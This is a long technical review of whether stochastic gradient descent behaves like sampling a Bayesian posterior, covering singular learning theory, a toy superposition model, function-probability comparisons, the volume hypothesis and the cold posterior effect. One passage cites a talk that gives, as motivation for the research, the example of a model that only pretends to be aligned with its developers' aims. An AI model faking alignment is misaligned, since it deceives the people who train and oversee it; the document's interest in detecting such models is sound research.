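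Chaudhari and Soatto further argued that unequal noise makes the weights circulate in closed loops instead of jittering around a minimum. They trained a small network for 100,000 passes through shrunken MNIST digits and found that the weights' movement had slow components, with correlations over very long times. This is good evidence against a simple random walk but weaker evidence for loops, because a slow drift through a nearly flat region could leave similar traces.

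### SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape

A newer theory, from *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026), allows for flat directions. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. The pores are regions of low loss, and the weights spread slowly because the pores are narrow and winding.

The theory measures the size of the pores with the learning coefficient λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^λ for small ε. If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in all others, λ = k/2. When λ is lower, more of the nearby weights have almost the same loss, so researchers use λ to measure a solution's complexity.

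A second number, the spectral dimension dₛ, describes how fast SGD spreads through the pores. The distance from the starting point then grows with time as t^(dₛ/2λ), compared with t^½ for an ordinary random walk. In a region where λ is constant, Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a steady state proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the loss per example and

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

The length ξ is the scale over which the theory averages out small irregularities. Apart from the prior, the steady state is a posterior at temperature nD. Since D depends on λ, regions of different complexity have different temperatures. The paper concludes that SGD samples a tempered posterior restricted to the regions it can reach, and offers this as an explanation for earlier findings that training and random sampling often produce the same functions.

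The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a local steady state and diffusion that is equally fast in all directions. Chaudhari and Soatto's measurements conflict with the last assumption. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify it by proving that the differences between directions become small when the learning rate is low or the batches are large. But the differences shrink only because the noise shrinks in every direction. The ratios of the noise between directions stay the same, and those ratios produced the unequal temperatures in the quadratic example.

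The first set of experiments tested how far the weights move during training. It covered fully connected networks on MNIST, image classifiers fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and language models with 1 to 33 million weights trained on simple children's stories. For the image classifiers and language models, a power law in training time explained at least 98% of the variation in the logarithm of distance. This is a limited test, because dₛ is calculated from the slope of the same curve used to test the fit. For the image classifiers, the exponent was at most 0.004, so doubling the training time would increase the distance by at most about 0.3%. The fit was less consistent with Adam, and in one language model the weights moved away faster than a random walk, which the theory rules out for late SGD.

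A second experiment, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, compared SGD's solutions with posterior samples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons from 500 random starts, on 512 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the Langevin samples. The shares differed, but agreed closely after a correction for λ, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (0 means identical distributions).

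Two choices made this agreement easier to obtain. The Langevin chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so they were unlikely to find solutions that SGD misses. The researchers also chose the value of ξ that brought SGD's distribution closest to the theory. That value, 0.5, is hard to reconcile with their general account, in which diffusion is faster where λ is low, because the formula gives that result only when ξ is above 1.

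### How the best solution changes with more data

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights can change without changing the output. Its central formula concerns the free energy F of a region of weights, which is −log of the region's posterior probability, up to a constant shared by all regions:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

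L is the lowest loss per example in the region. The second term measures volume. At T = 1, the posterior gives substantial probability to weights whose loss per example is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of these weights is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative log contributes the term λ log n. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple solution with a higher loss can be the most probable on a small dataset, but become less probable than a more complex, more accurate one as data accumulate.

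Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a network small enough to analyse exactly. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In Chen and colleagues' version, the network's task is to compress six inputs into two hidden neurons and then reconstruct them. Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1.

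The hidden layer represents each input as an arrow in a plane. The output for an input is the dot product of its arrow with the hidden activations, plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere, so good solutions spread them into regular polygons. In the pentagon solution, only five of the six inputs have arrows. In the hexagon, all six do, but neighbours interfere more. When one input equals 1, the hexagon reconstructs it as 1.13 and wrongly gives each neighbour 0.25, while the pentagon gives 1.09 and 0.14. Because the polygon determines how similar the hidden representations are to each other, this experiment compares features directly.

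The network has 18 weights and biases. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions that matter for the hexagon, so its λ is half that, 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias add three more free directions, so λ is 7. The losses are 0.04819 for the hexagon and 0.06874 for the pentagon. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, which penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. The constant is 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon.

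| Examples n | F, pentagon | F, hexagon | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.5 | 61.1 | pentagon, by about 730 to 1 |
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | pentagon, by about 34 to 1 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | nearly equal |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | hexagon, by about 39 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | hexagon, by about 1,700 to 1 |

The predicted switch is at n = 601. Without the constants it would be at about 445, so the formula's two main terms are not enough for an accurate prediction at this size.

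Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior with a version of HMC, using six chains from random starts for each of ten datasets at every n. The samples switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. However, the paper's likelihood contains a factor of ½ that the listed losses omit. With that factor, the formula would predict a switch near 1,300 examples, so the agreement holds only if the sampler also omitted the factor.

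### Where SGD follows the same sequence

The same polygons appear during SGD training. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting them near a square, a solution that uses at most four of the six inputs. The loss stayed level while the arrows were near one known solution, then dropped as they moved to another. The estimated λ rose with each drop. The researchers also started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100 and saw plateaus at the same known solutions.

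Only some of SGD's transitions have a clear counterpart in the posterior. The predicted sizes in the table are the values of n at which the two solutions become equally probable.

| Change of solution | Posterior, as n grows | SGD, as training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Square to pentagon | predicted near n = 380 | observed |
| Pentagon to hexagon | predicted at 601, sampled at 600–700 | never observed |
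| Pentagon to pentagon with a positive bias for the unused input | predicted near 1,600, when the hexagon is far more probable than either | observed |
| Two changes between squares with some inputs switched off | unclear, because the formula is unreliable at small n | observed |

With the 1,000 examples used for training, SGD can learn different features from those the posterior favors. Under the posterior, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon and about 50,000 times as probable as the pentagon with a positive bias, yet some SGD runs ended at one of these pentagons. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier or a long distance may separate the pentagon from the hexagon. They deliberately started SGD near high-loss solutions, so the runs do not show how often SGD would reach the hexagon from ordinary random weights.

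They propose that every transition in SGD has a counterpart in the posterior, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The counterpart need only be a value of n at which the two solutions swap rank in posterior probability, even if a third has nearly all the probability. Ignoring the constants, such an n exists whenever the later solution has lower loss and higher λ. The hypothesis therefore mainly predicts that SGD moves from simpler to more complex solutions as it lowers the loss, and does not predict that SGD will end at the most probable one.

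### The case for using the theory on trained networks

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the toy-model study, says in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that SGD in the toy model "does seem to do the thing that the Bayesian posterior wants to do", though he calls this "very unclear in general". He also says that theory does not yet justify replacing the number of examples with training time.

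Murfet expects the comparison to work best when training could settle on either of two similar solutions, one simpler and one more accurate. If the solutions are far apart, the result depends on the whole path of training. He also points to deep linear networks. When started from small weights, these appear to fit simple approximations of their target first and add complexity in steps. He thinks the posterior moves through the same sequence as data accumulate.

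His other argument does not depend on SGD sampling the posterior. The learning coefficient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, so researchers can measure it in any trained network and see whether it tracks changes in internal structure. In a language model with three million weights, Murfet and his colleagues used it to divide training into four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss. He trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values, which he thinks are probably wrong for such models.

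Researchers in AI safety want such a measure because two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland gives the example of a model that only pretends to be aligned with its developers' aims. He argues that training data shape a network's internal structure, which shapes its behaviour, and that alignment therefore requires understanding how data produce structure. He models SGD as an "idealized Bayesian learning process", derives predictions, and checks them on networks trained with SGD. He acknowledges that this leaves a gap between the theory and real training.

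### Does anything draw SGD to singular points?

The posterior concentrates near singular points because more of the surrounding weights have low loss. Critics object that SGD follows gradients, and there is no evident reason this would lead it to such points. The network with two weights illustrates the objection when its target is 0 and the loss per example is ½(aw)². The solutions form two lines, a = 0 and w = 0, and the point where they cross has more low-loss weights around it than any other solution.

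With unit priors and T = 1, the larger of |a| and |w| has a median of 1.05 under the prior. In the posterior, the median falls to 0.28 with 10,000 examples and 0.16 with a million, so the weights concentrate slowly around the crossing as the number of examples grows. Gradient flow conserves a² − w² and stops on one of the lines, at a distance from the crossing that depends only on its starting point. When the starting weights are drawn from the prior, the larger of the final |a| and |w| has a median of 0.85, regardless of the number of examples.

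Finite steps and noisy labels can supply the missing attraction. In this network, each SGD step multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error on the current batch. With η = 0.01, batches of one example and errors of typical size 1, the imbalance halves about every 7,000 steps, and the weights drift towards the crossing. If the network fits every example exactly, e is zero and the drift stops. SGD can therefore approach the same point as the posterior, but its speed depends on the learning rate and label noise, neither of which appears in λ.

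Filan raises a related difficulty about the starting weights. Their variance can determine whether a network learns features at all, whereas the prior enters the free energy only through a term that does not grow with the dataset size n. Murfet replies that this term can still matter at realistic dataset sizes, as it did in the toy model. That is plausible for moderate n, but for very large n the prior's influence on the choice between regions fades, while the starting weights may still determine where SGD ends.

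### Is the formula accurate for large networks?

Dmitry Vaintrob separately objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, even for the posterior, the free-energy formula is exact only as the dataset size n goes to infinity with the number of weights fixed. This is a problem for large networks because the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy could, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of weights.

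A calculation shows how large the error can be. Take a model with a million weights, a unit prior and a quadratic loss whose curvature in the i-th direction is 1/i. In the limit of unlimited data, every direction contributes to the free energy and λ is 500,000. With n examples, the i-th direction contributes noticeably only once n is comparable to i. The free energy therefore grows with log n as if λ were about 3,500 at 1,000 examples and about 347,000 at a million. A formula with a single fixed λ would fail over this whole range.

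Vaintrob argues that real weight matrices have this kind of gradual spectrum. When a low-rank product approximates such a matrix, the formula requires a clear gap between the singular values that matter and those that are zero. In practice, most of the values fall off smoothly as a power law, and he reports that the formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. In his other example, addition modulo a prime number, a mean-field theory matches experiments, and the free energy depends mainly on the number of neurons and the weight distribution they share, rather than being determined by any single solution or its surroundings.

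The toy model doesn't resolve this objection, because it has only 18 weights and its solutions are known exactly. Murfet accepts that it is still uncertain whether these transitions are relevant to very large models. One of his proposals is to measure λ for one part of a network, such as a single attention head, while holding the other weights fixed. This reduces the number of dimensions and can reveal changes that don't show up in the total loss, but the formula may still be inaccurate for that part.

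Vaintrob grants that worst-case errors often do not appear in practice, and he praises experiments that relate λ and similar quantities to what networks learn. But he objects that researchers treat these results as confirmation of the formula when they support only a broader link between statistical physics and learning. His position is close to Murfet's view that λ is useful even without a proven link between SGD and the posterior. However, an estimate of λ around trained weights describes the posterior only near the solution SGD found. In the toy model, an estimate made at the pentagon would not show that the hexagon was 1,700 times as probable.

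## How often training and random sampling find the same function

Unlike the toy model, a network with millions of weights has too many solutions to list, but researchers can group them by the predictions they make. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often training reaches each group with the group's posterior probability. They concluded that training comes close to sampling from the posterior.

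### One function for each list of labels

Mingard and colleagues define a function as the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed test set. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists. Under this definition, two networks compute the same function if they label all 100 images alike, however much their weights and hidden layers differ.

Each function then has two probabilities. The first is the share of training runs that end at it. Every run starts from new random weights and stops after the first pass in which the network labels all the training examples correctly. The second is the function's posterior probability. If we drew random weights from the prior many times and kept only the networks that label every training example correctly, this would be the function's share of the networks kept.

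The randomly sampled networks that are kept all fit the training data equally well, so only the prior can make one function more probable than another. If training finds each function with the same probability as random sampling, the architecture and the prior over its weights determine which solution training finds, and the optimiser only has to find one that fits the data.

Sampling random weights until a network labels 10,000 images correctly would take too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with the NNGP kernel. For squared error, they drew up to ten million sets of outputs from the exact Gaussian posterior and turned each output into a label by its sign. The posterior for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no exact formula, so they used an approximation called expectation propagation. This method tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied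 its results by a constant, which was 3.6 for the main network but 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. The squared-error experiments are therefore better evidence.

### How closely the probabilities agree

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used SGD to train a fully connected ReLU network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST). The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They also tested a convolutional network on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) on film reviews, and a smaller fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere.

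| Squared-error experiment | Training / test examples | Error, trained | Error, posterior | Share of training runs at shared functions | Share of posterior at shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Clothing, SGD | 10,000 / 100 | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 45,000 / 50 | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
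| Ionosphere, Adam | 301 / 50 | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

On the digits, 913 functions turned up in both samples, and a few tens of these made up 90% of the probability under either method. The two methods' probabilities for these leading functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although an average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The lower overlap for film reviews may be partly due to the small sample of 2,200 training runs.

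Another of the paper's findings makes the match on the digits less surprising. A few test images are much harder than the rest, and the network's errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole list of labels is therefore close to the product of the probabilities of the individual labels, so two methods that roughly agree on which images are hard will also agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions.

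Suppose that only three images are ever misclassified. One method gets them wrong with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the other with 0.6, 0.05 and 0.04. These probabilities differ by a factor of two on the second and third images. But the two methods would look closely matched on a logarithmic plot of the eight possible functions, because their probabilities for each function agree to within a factor of 2.6, while the functions range in probability by a factor of more than 400.

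### Where training departs from the posterior

Changing the optimiser or batch size does not change the posterior, so any resulting change in the functions found must come from training. With cross-entropy loss on the digits, the test error varied by a factor of 2.6.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
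| Adam, learning rate × 4 | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |

Smaller batches lowered Adam's test error here, and a higher learning rate partly made up for a large batch. With squared-error loss, the effect of batch size reversed, and test error fell from 1.88% at a batch size of 32 to 1.22% at 128. Training for 64 more passes after reaching a perfect fit lowered Adam's test error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought its function probabilities closer to the posterior's. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because Adam's probabilities stayed strongly correlated with the posterior's, even when the learning rate varied by a factor of 800.

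The match weakened much more when the data constrained the network less. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, the functions found in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the runs trained with Adagrad. The Adagrad runs had an average error of 2.68%, about half the posterior's 5.29%. When the researchers randomised 20% of the labels in a set of 10,000, the shared functions made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Here the SGD runs had the higher error, 13.4% against the posterior's 5.8%.

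Mingard and colleagues explain both the match and its limits by comparing volumes. A function's posterior probability measures how much of the weight space produces it, and its training probability measures how many starting points lead to it. If posterior probabilities vary over many orders of magnitude, training probabilities will probably follow them, even if the details of training shift each one by a factor of ten. Noisy labels spread the posterior over more functions, so those details matter more.

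### The objection about the fixed kernel

The NNGP kernel does not learn features, so the experiments compare trained networks, which may have learned features, with a posterior that cannot. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* raises this objection and predicts that the match will break down on more complex tasks, as earlier matches between kernels and networks tended to.

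A close match under these conditions may occur because any features that SGD learned made little difference to predictions on these easy tasks. Alternatively, the features may have changed the hidden layers in ways that can't be detected from a list of labels, as with the class blocks that leave a linear network's average prediction unchanged. In either case, the match is evidence about predictions, but not about whether the posterior contains SGD's features.

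The test can at least detect differences between two fixed kernels. When Mingard and colleagues repeated the digits experiment with the NTK, it matched SGD less well than the first kernel had, even though the NTK describes gradient training at infinite width. It missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. They suspect that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate is responsible.

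One experiment in the paper samples the posterior directly instead of using the kernel. Its network has seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which is small enough to draw ten billion sets of random weights and keep those that fit 32 training examples. The posterior and SGD probabilities again agreed to within about an order of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as posterior sampling did. Because the network is finite, its posterior could in principle involve feature learning. But the researchers had to choose targets that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise no sample would have fitted the data, and such targets are the least likely to require new features.

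### Can feature learning change the posterior's predictions?

In an online discussion of the result, a co-author replied that the kernel's lack of feature learning does not matter, because the kernel is used only to measure how much of the weight space each function occupies. The co-author also argued that feature learning makes no difference to the posterior's predictions, even at finite width. According to this argument, if we freeze the hidden layers at random values, sample only the output weights, and discard any hidden layers that cannot fit the data, we get the same distribution of functions as if we had sampled every layer.

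At infinite width, all random hidden layers are equally useful, so sampling all the weights together gives the same distribution of functions as freezing random hidden layers and sampling only the output weights. This is not true in general. Suppose that 1% of random hidden layers contain a feature that suits the task. With these layers, one random set of output weights in ten fits the data, while with the other 99%, one in a million does. If we freeze each hidden layer and redraw the output weights until they fit, 1% of the final networks have the useful feature. If we draw all the weights together and keep only the networks that fit, 99.9% have it. The posterior learns features through this selection, which can change its predictions.

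The author also claimed that networks need to learn features mainly so that they can use fewer neurons, since a network with random hidden layers may have to be very wide to represent the target function. This is not the whole explanation, because a very wide network with fixed features can represent a sparse parity but needs far more examples to learn it than a network that learns features.

A critic in the same discussion argued that SGD and posterior sampling must work differently, because SGD can learn features at infinite width whereas posterior samples can do so only at finite width. That contrast depends on the scaling, since the posterior's features also change at infinite width in mean-field scaling. The author accepted that settling the question would require rigorously comparing SGD with the posterior of the same finite network.

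Mingard and colleagues attribute good generalisation to the strong bias of random networks towards simple functions. A comment under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* points out that this bias could mean that every highly probable function is simple, or that every simple function is highly probable. The mathematical results support only the first claim. For example, parity of four inputs is a simple rule, but a very wide random network almost never produces it. A match between training and random sampling on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to whether they match on tasks like parity.

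### Tasks on which the kernel fails

Later work from the same Oxford group identifies more such tasks. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of learned features as the test error of NTK regression minus that of the trained network. On CIFAR-10, NTK regression did about as well as a convolutional network up to about 10,000 training images. They also tested staircase functions, which are sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Each term builds on the one before, so a network can find the relevant inputs one at a time. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the trained networks' error on these functions was orders of magnitude lower than that of NTK regression.

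Staircase functions would be a harder test of whether SGD samples the posterior. The test would need samples from the posterior of a finite network, because an NNGP estimate would probably fail on these functions, and that failure would come from the kernel rather than the posterior.

The same paper shows that the amount of feature learning does not reliably indicate how useful it is. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which contain nothing that could help on new examples. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by a similar amount with either kind of label. On staircase functions, it changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference with little effect on the test error. Equal kernel change in posterior samples and trained networks would therefore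 not show that they had learned the same features, or even useful ones.

### Strong and weak forms of the volume hypothesis

The idea that training favours solutions in proportion to the space they occupy is known as the volume hypothesis, a name that Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish three versions:

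- The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior.
- The basin version is that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of that region. Within a region, training may favour some weights over others.
- The restricted version is that, for suitable pairs of low-loss regions, the difference in volume affects the outcome more than any preference of the optimiser.

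They consider the strong version likely false for real networks. Even Langevin sampling, which satisfies it in principle, would take unrealistically long to mix. SGD also gets the distribution wrong at small scales, as Mandt and colleagues' unequal temperatures show. This mismatch arises even without noise, because gradient flow near a quadratic minimum shrinks the variance along a direction of curvature h by a factor of exp(−2ht). After one unit of time, the variance falls to 0.14 of its starting value for a curvature of 1, and to 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a curvature of 10. In a low-temperature posterior, the two variances would differ only by a factor of ten.

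The weaker versions survive this argument because they do not depend on how the weights are spread within a region. For two low-loss regions A and B,

P(A)/P(B) = (prior volume of A / prior volume of B) × (average density in A / average density in B)

where density is the probability that training assigns to a set of weights, relative to the prior. Suppose A has a million times the volume of B, but training favours the weights in B by a factor of 100. Training then ends in A 10,000 times as often as in B. The strong version is false in this case, since it would require equal densities at equal loss, but the restricted version holds.

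The teacher-student experiments also count against the strong version, because Adam stalled before reaching the solution with most of the posterior probability. They do not test the weaker versions, which compare only regions of low training loss, because an unspecialised student cannot closely fit a training set with ten times as many examples as hidden weights.

### Measuring the space around a trained network

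To test the hypothesis, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that random initial weights would fall in the neighbourhood of a trained network and behave almost exactly like it. They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original by a set amount, usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. Repeating this in many directions gives the shape of the neighbourhood, and the total prior probability inside that shape is the local volume.

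Volume is hard to estimate from distances to the edge in random directions because it depends on distance raised to the power n, where n is the number of weights. A few very long directions therefore contribute nearly all of the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10, the distance from the center to the edge in a random direction is almost always about 1.4, but a ball with the same volume has a radius of 3.2. A typical estimate of the ellipsoid's volume is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰.

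Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra weight this gives them. They find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. The estimates are still lower bounds in practice, because underestimates can be very large, while the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ.

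For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is much smaller than any probability in the function comparison because a match requires nearly the same predicted probabilities across a sample of text, rather than the same labels on 100 images, and because the estimate does not condition on fitting the training data. The exponent works out to nearly 12 powers of ten per weight, more than the 9.6 decimal digits of information that a 32-bit number can hold. Either the true probability is much higher, or training has moved many weights to values that are very rare at initialisation.

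Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and one "poisoned" by also rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images, which made it generalise worse while still fitting its training data. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference was visible even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume until around 30,000 steps, which is also when the losses on the validation and poison images diverged strongly from each other.

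This result links volume to generalisation, but it does not show that volume determines where SGD ends up. The poisoned network was trained on a different loss, so the experiment did not test which of the two solutions a single training procedure would reach. Scherlis and Belrose say that confirming or refuting any specific version of the volume hypothesis needs more research. They propose measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, and comparing it with the volume around the trained network.

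## Image classifiers, cold posteriors and full-scale Monte Carlo

The local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose measured describe only the region around an already trained network. Other researchers have sampled the posteriors of image and text classifiers directly. An early and influential result was that these posteriors predict worse than networks trained in the ordinary way unless the temperature T is lowered below 1. If that held in general, a posterior at T = 1 would be a doubtful guide to what trained networks learn.

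### The cold posterior effect

Florian Wenzel, Kevin Roth and colleagues reported this result in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They used mini-batch Langevin sampling with momentum to sample two networks. The first was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with connections that skip layers, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The second was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional layers with a network that reads text word by word, and it classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

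At T = 1, the average of 27 sampled ResNets classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. On the film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 reached 82.0%, also worse than SGD. Lowering T improved both results. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was clear once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 the averaged samples beat the SGD network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

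Wenzel and colleagues cooled the prior along with the loss, so lowering T reduced the noise but left the rate of weight decay unchanged. As T falls, Langevin sampling gradually becomes gradient training with weight decay, as in Lavie and colleagues' attention experiments. An average of samples at T = 0.0001 is therefore close to an average of trained networks, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about the posterior at T = 1.

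### Inexact sampling as a cause

One possible cause is that the sampler did not reach the posterior. In a correct simulation, the momenta have a known distribution, so Wenzel and colleagues checked how often they fell within its 99% range. The share was 98.9% for the ResNet and 95.4% for the text network. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with HMC, and both predicted best at T = 1. They also estimated that with infinitely many samples, the ResNet's cross-entropy on test images would fall from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than at low temperature.

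These checks are good at detecting an inaccurate simulation, but they can easily miss that a chain has explored only part of the posterior. A chain can follow its equations closely and never leave one region, as the metastable chains in deep ReLU networks did.

The result on film reviews was also fragile. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and got 85.5% at T = 1, where the original paper had reported about 81%. They note that mini-batch noise and finite steps tend to spread the samples too widely. Raising T has a similar effect, so lowering it may partly correct for these errors.

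Cruder approximations can produce a cold posterior effect without data augmentation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Cooling helped markedly with methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight, but mattered much less with methods that train several networks together and push their weights apart. Cheng and colleagues tested no Monte Carlo sampler, so their experiments do not establish what happened in Wenzel and colleagues' runs.

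### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet code with and without augmentation, using either batch normalisation, which normalises activations with statistics of the whole mini-batch, or filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately.

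| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | batch | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Yes | filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| No | batch | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| No | filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points when the data were augmented, but lowered it by two to three points when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. This is the clearest experiment on the causes of the cold posterior effect, because only augmentation differs between the upper and lower halves of the table.

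*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) summarises an explanation of why cooling helps when training images are augmented. Suppose a photograph and its shifted copies together carry as much information as three independent photographs. The usual loss averages over the copies and counts them as one, so the data have only a third of the influence they should have on the weights. Cooling the loss to T = 1/3 restores their full influence.

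Augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect, however. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Seth Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into the model consistently with Bayes' rule, and cooling still helped. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) reports that augmentation slightly reduced the effect in its classifier. Wenzel and colleagues had also tested a ResNet without augmentation or batch normalisation. Its accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.02, with almost equal cross-entropy, and they called the result slightly inconclusive.

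### Curated labels and poor priors

Laurence Aitchison proposed a different cause in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. The makers of benchmark datasets discard ambiguous images, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the model assumes. Suppose three people label every photograph, and the makers keep only the photographs on which all three agree. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 gives three agreeing "cat" labels a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22, so the loss for that photograph should count three times. This again amounts to cooling the loss to T = 1/3.

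According to the radio-galaxy study, Aitchison found that adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training labels reduced the effect, as this account predicts. But the account justifies only moderate cooling. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was clear only below T = 0.1, which would correspond to more than ten labellers agreeing on every image.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. They drew random ResNets from it and found that a typical one assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Rescaling the prior variance to suit each layer's size did not fix this. They also found that the best temperature fell as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider. However, such a prior can still lead to a good posterior, because 50,000 training images can outweigh it.

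Evidence about other priors is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report that Fortuin and colleagues had found a smaller effect in Monte Carlo samples with priors that have heavier tails than a Gaussian. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues saw little difference when they replaced the Gaussian with any of three heavier-tailed priors. Izmailov and colleagues tried three priors with HMC on the film reviews, and accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%.

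Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce a cold posterior effect on its own. They therefore expect no single cause and no simple remedy. Their view fits the conflicting results better than any single-cause explanation.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that, whatever the cause, cooling can help only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits the data. It also shows that a cooled posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so a low temperature does not by itself violate Bayes' rule.

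Underfitting could affect the hidden layers as well as the predictions. In Rubin and colleagues' cubic task, lowering the noise made some neurons align with the target's hidden direction. Lowering the posterior temperature of an image classifier might likewise produce new features. Wenzel and colleagues compared accuracy and cross-entropy across temperatures, but neither measure can show whether this happened.

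### HMC on 512 processors

Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips, using the full training set for every gradient. For CIFAR-10 they used 40,960 images without augmentation and a ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation. They ran three chains from different random weights, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. One sample took about 70,000 gradient steps and roughly an hour. The whole experiment used as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD through the data, while the SGD runs they compared it with lasted 500 passes.

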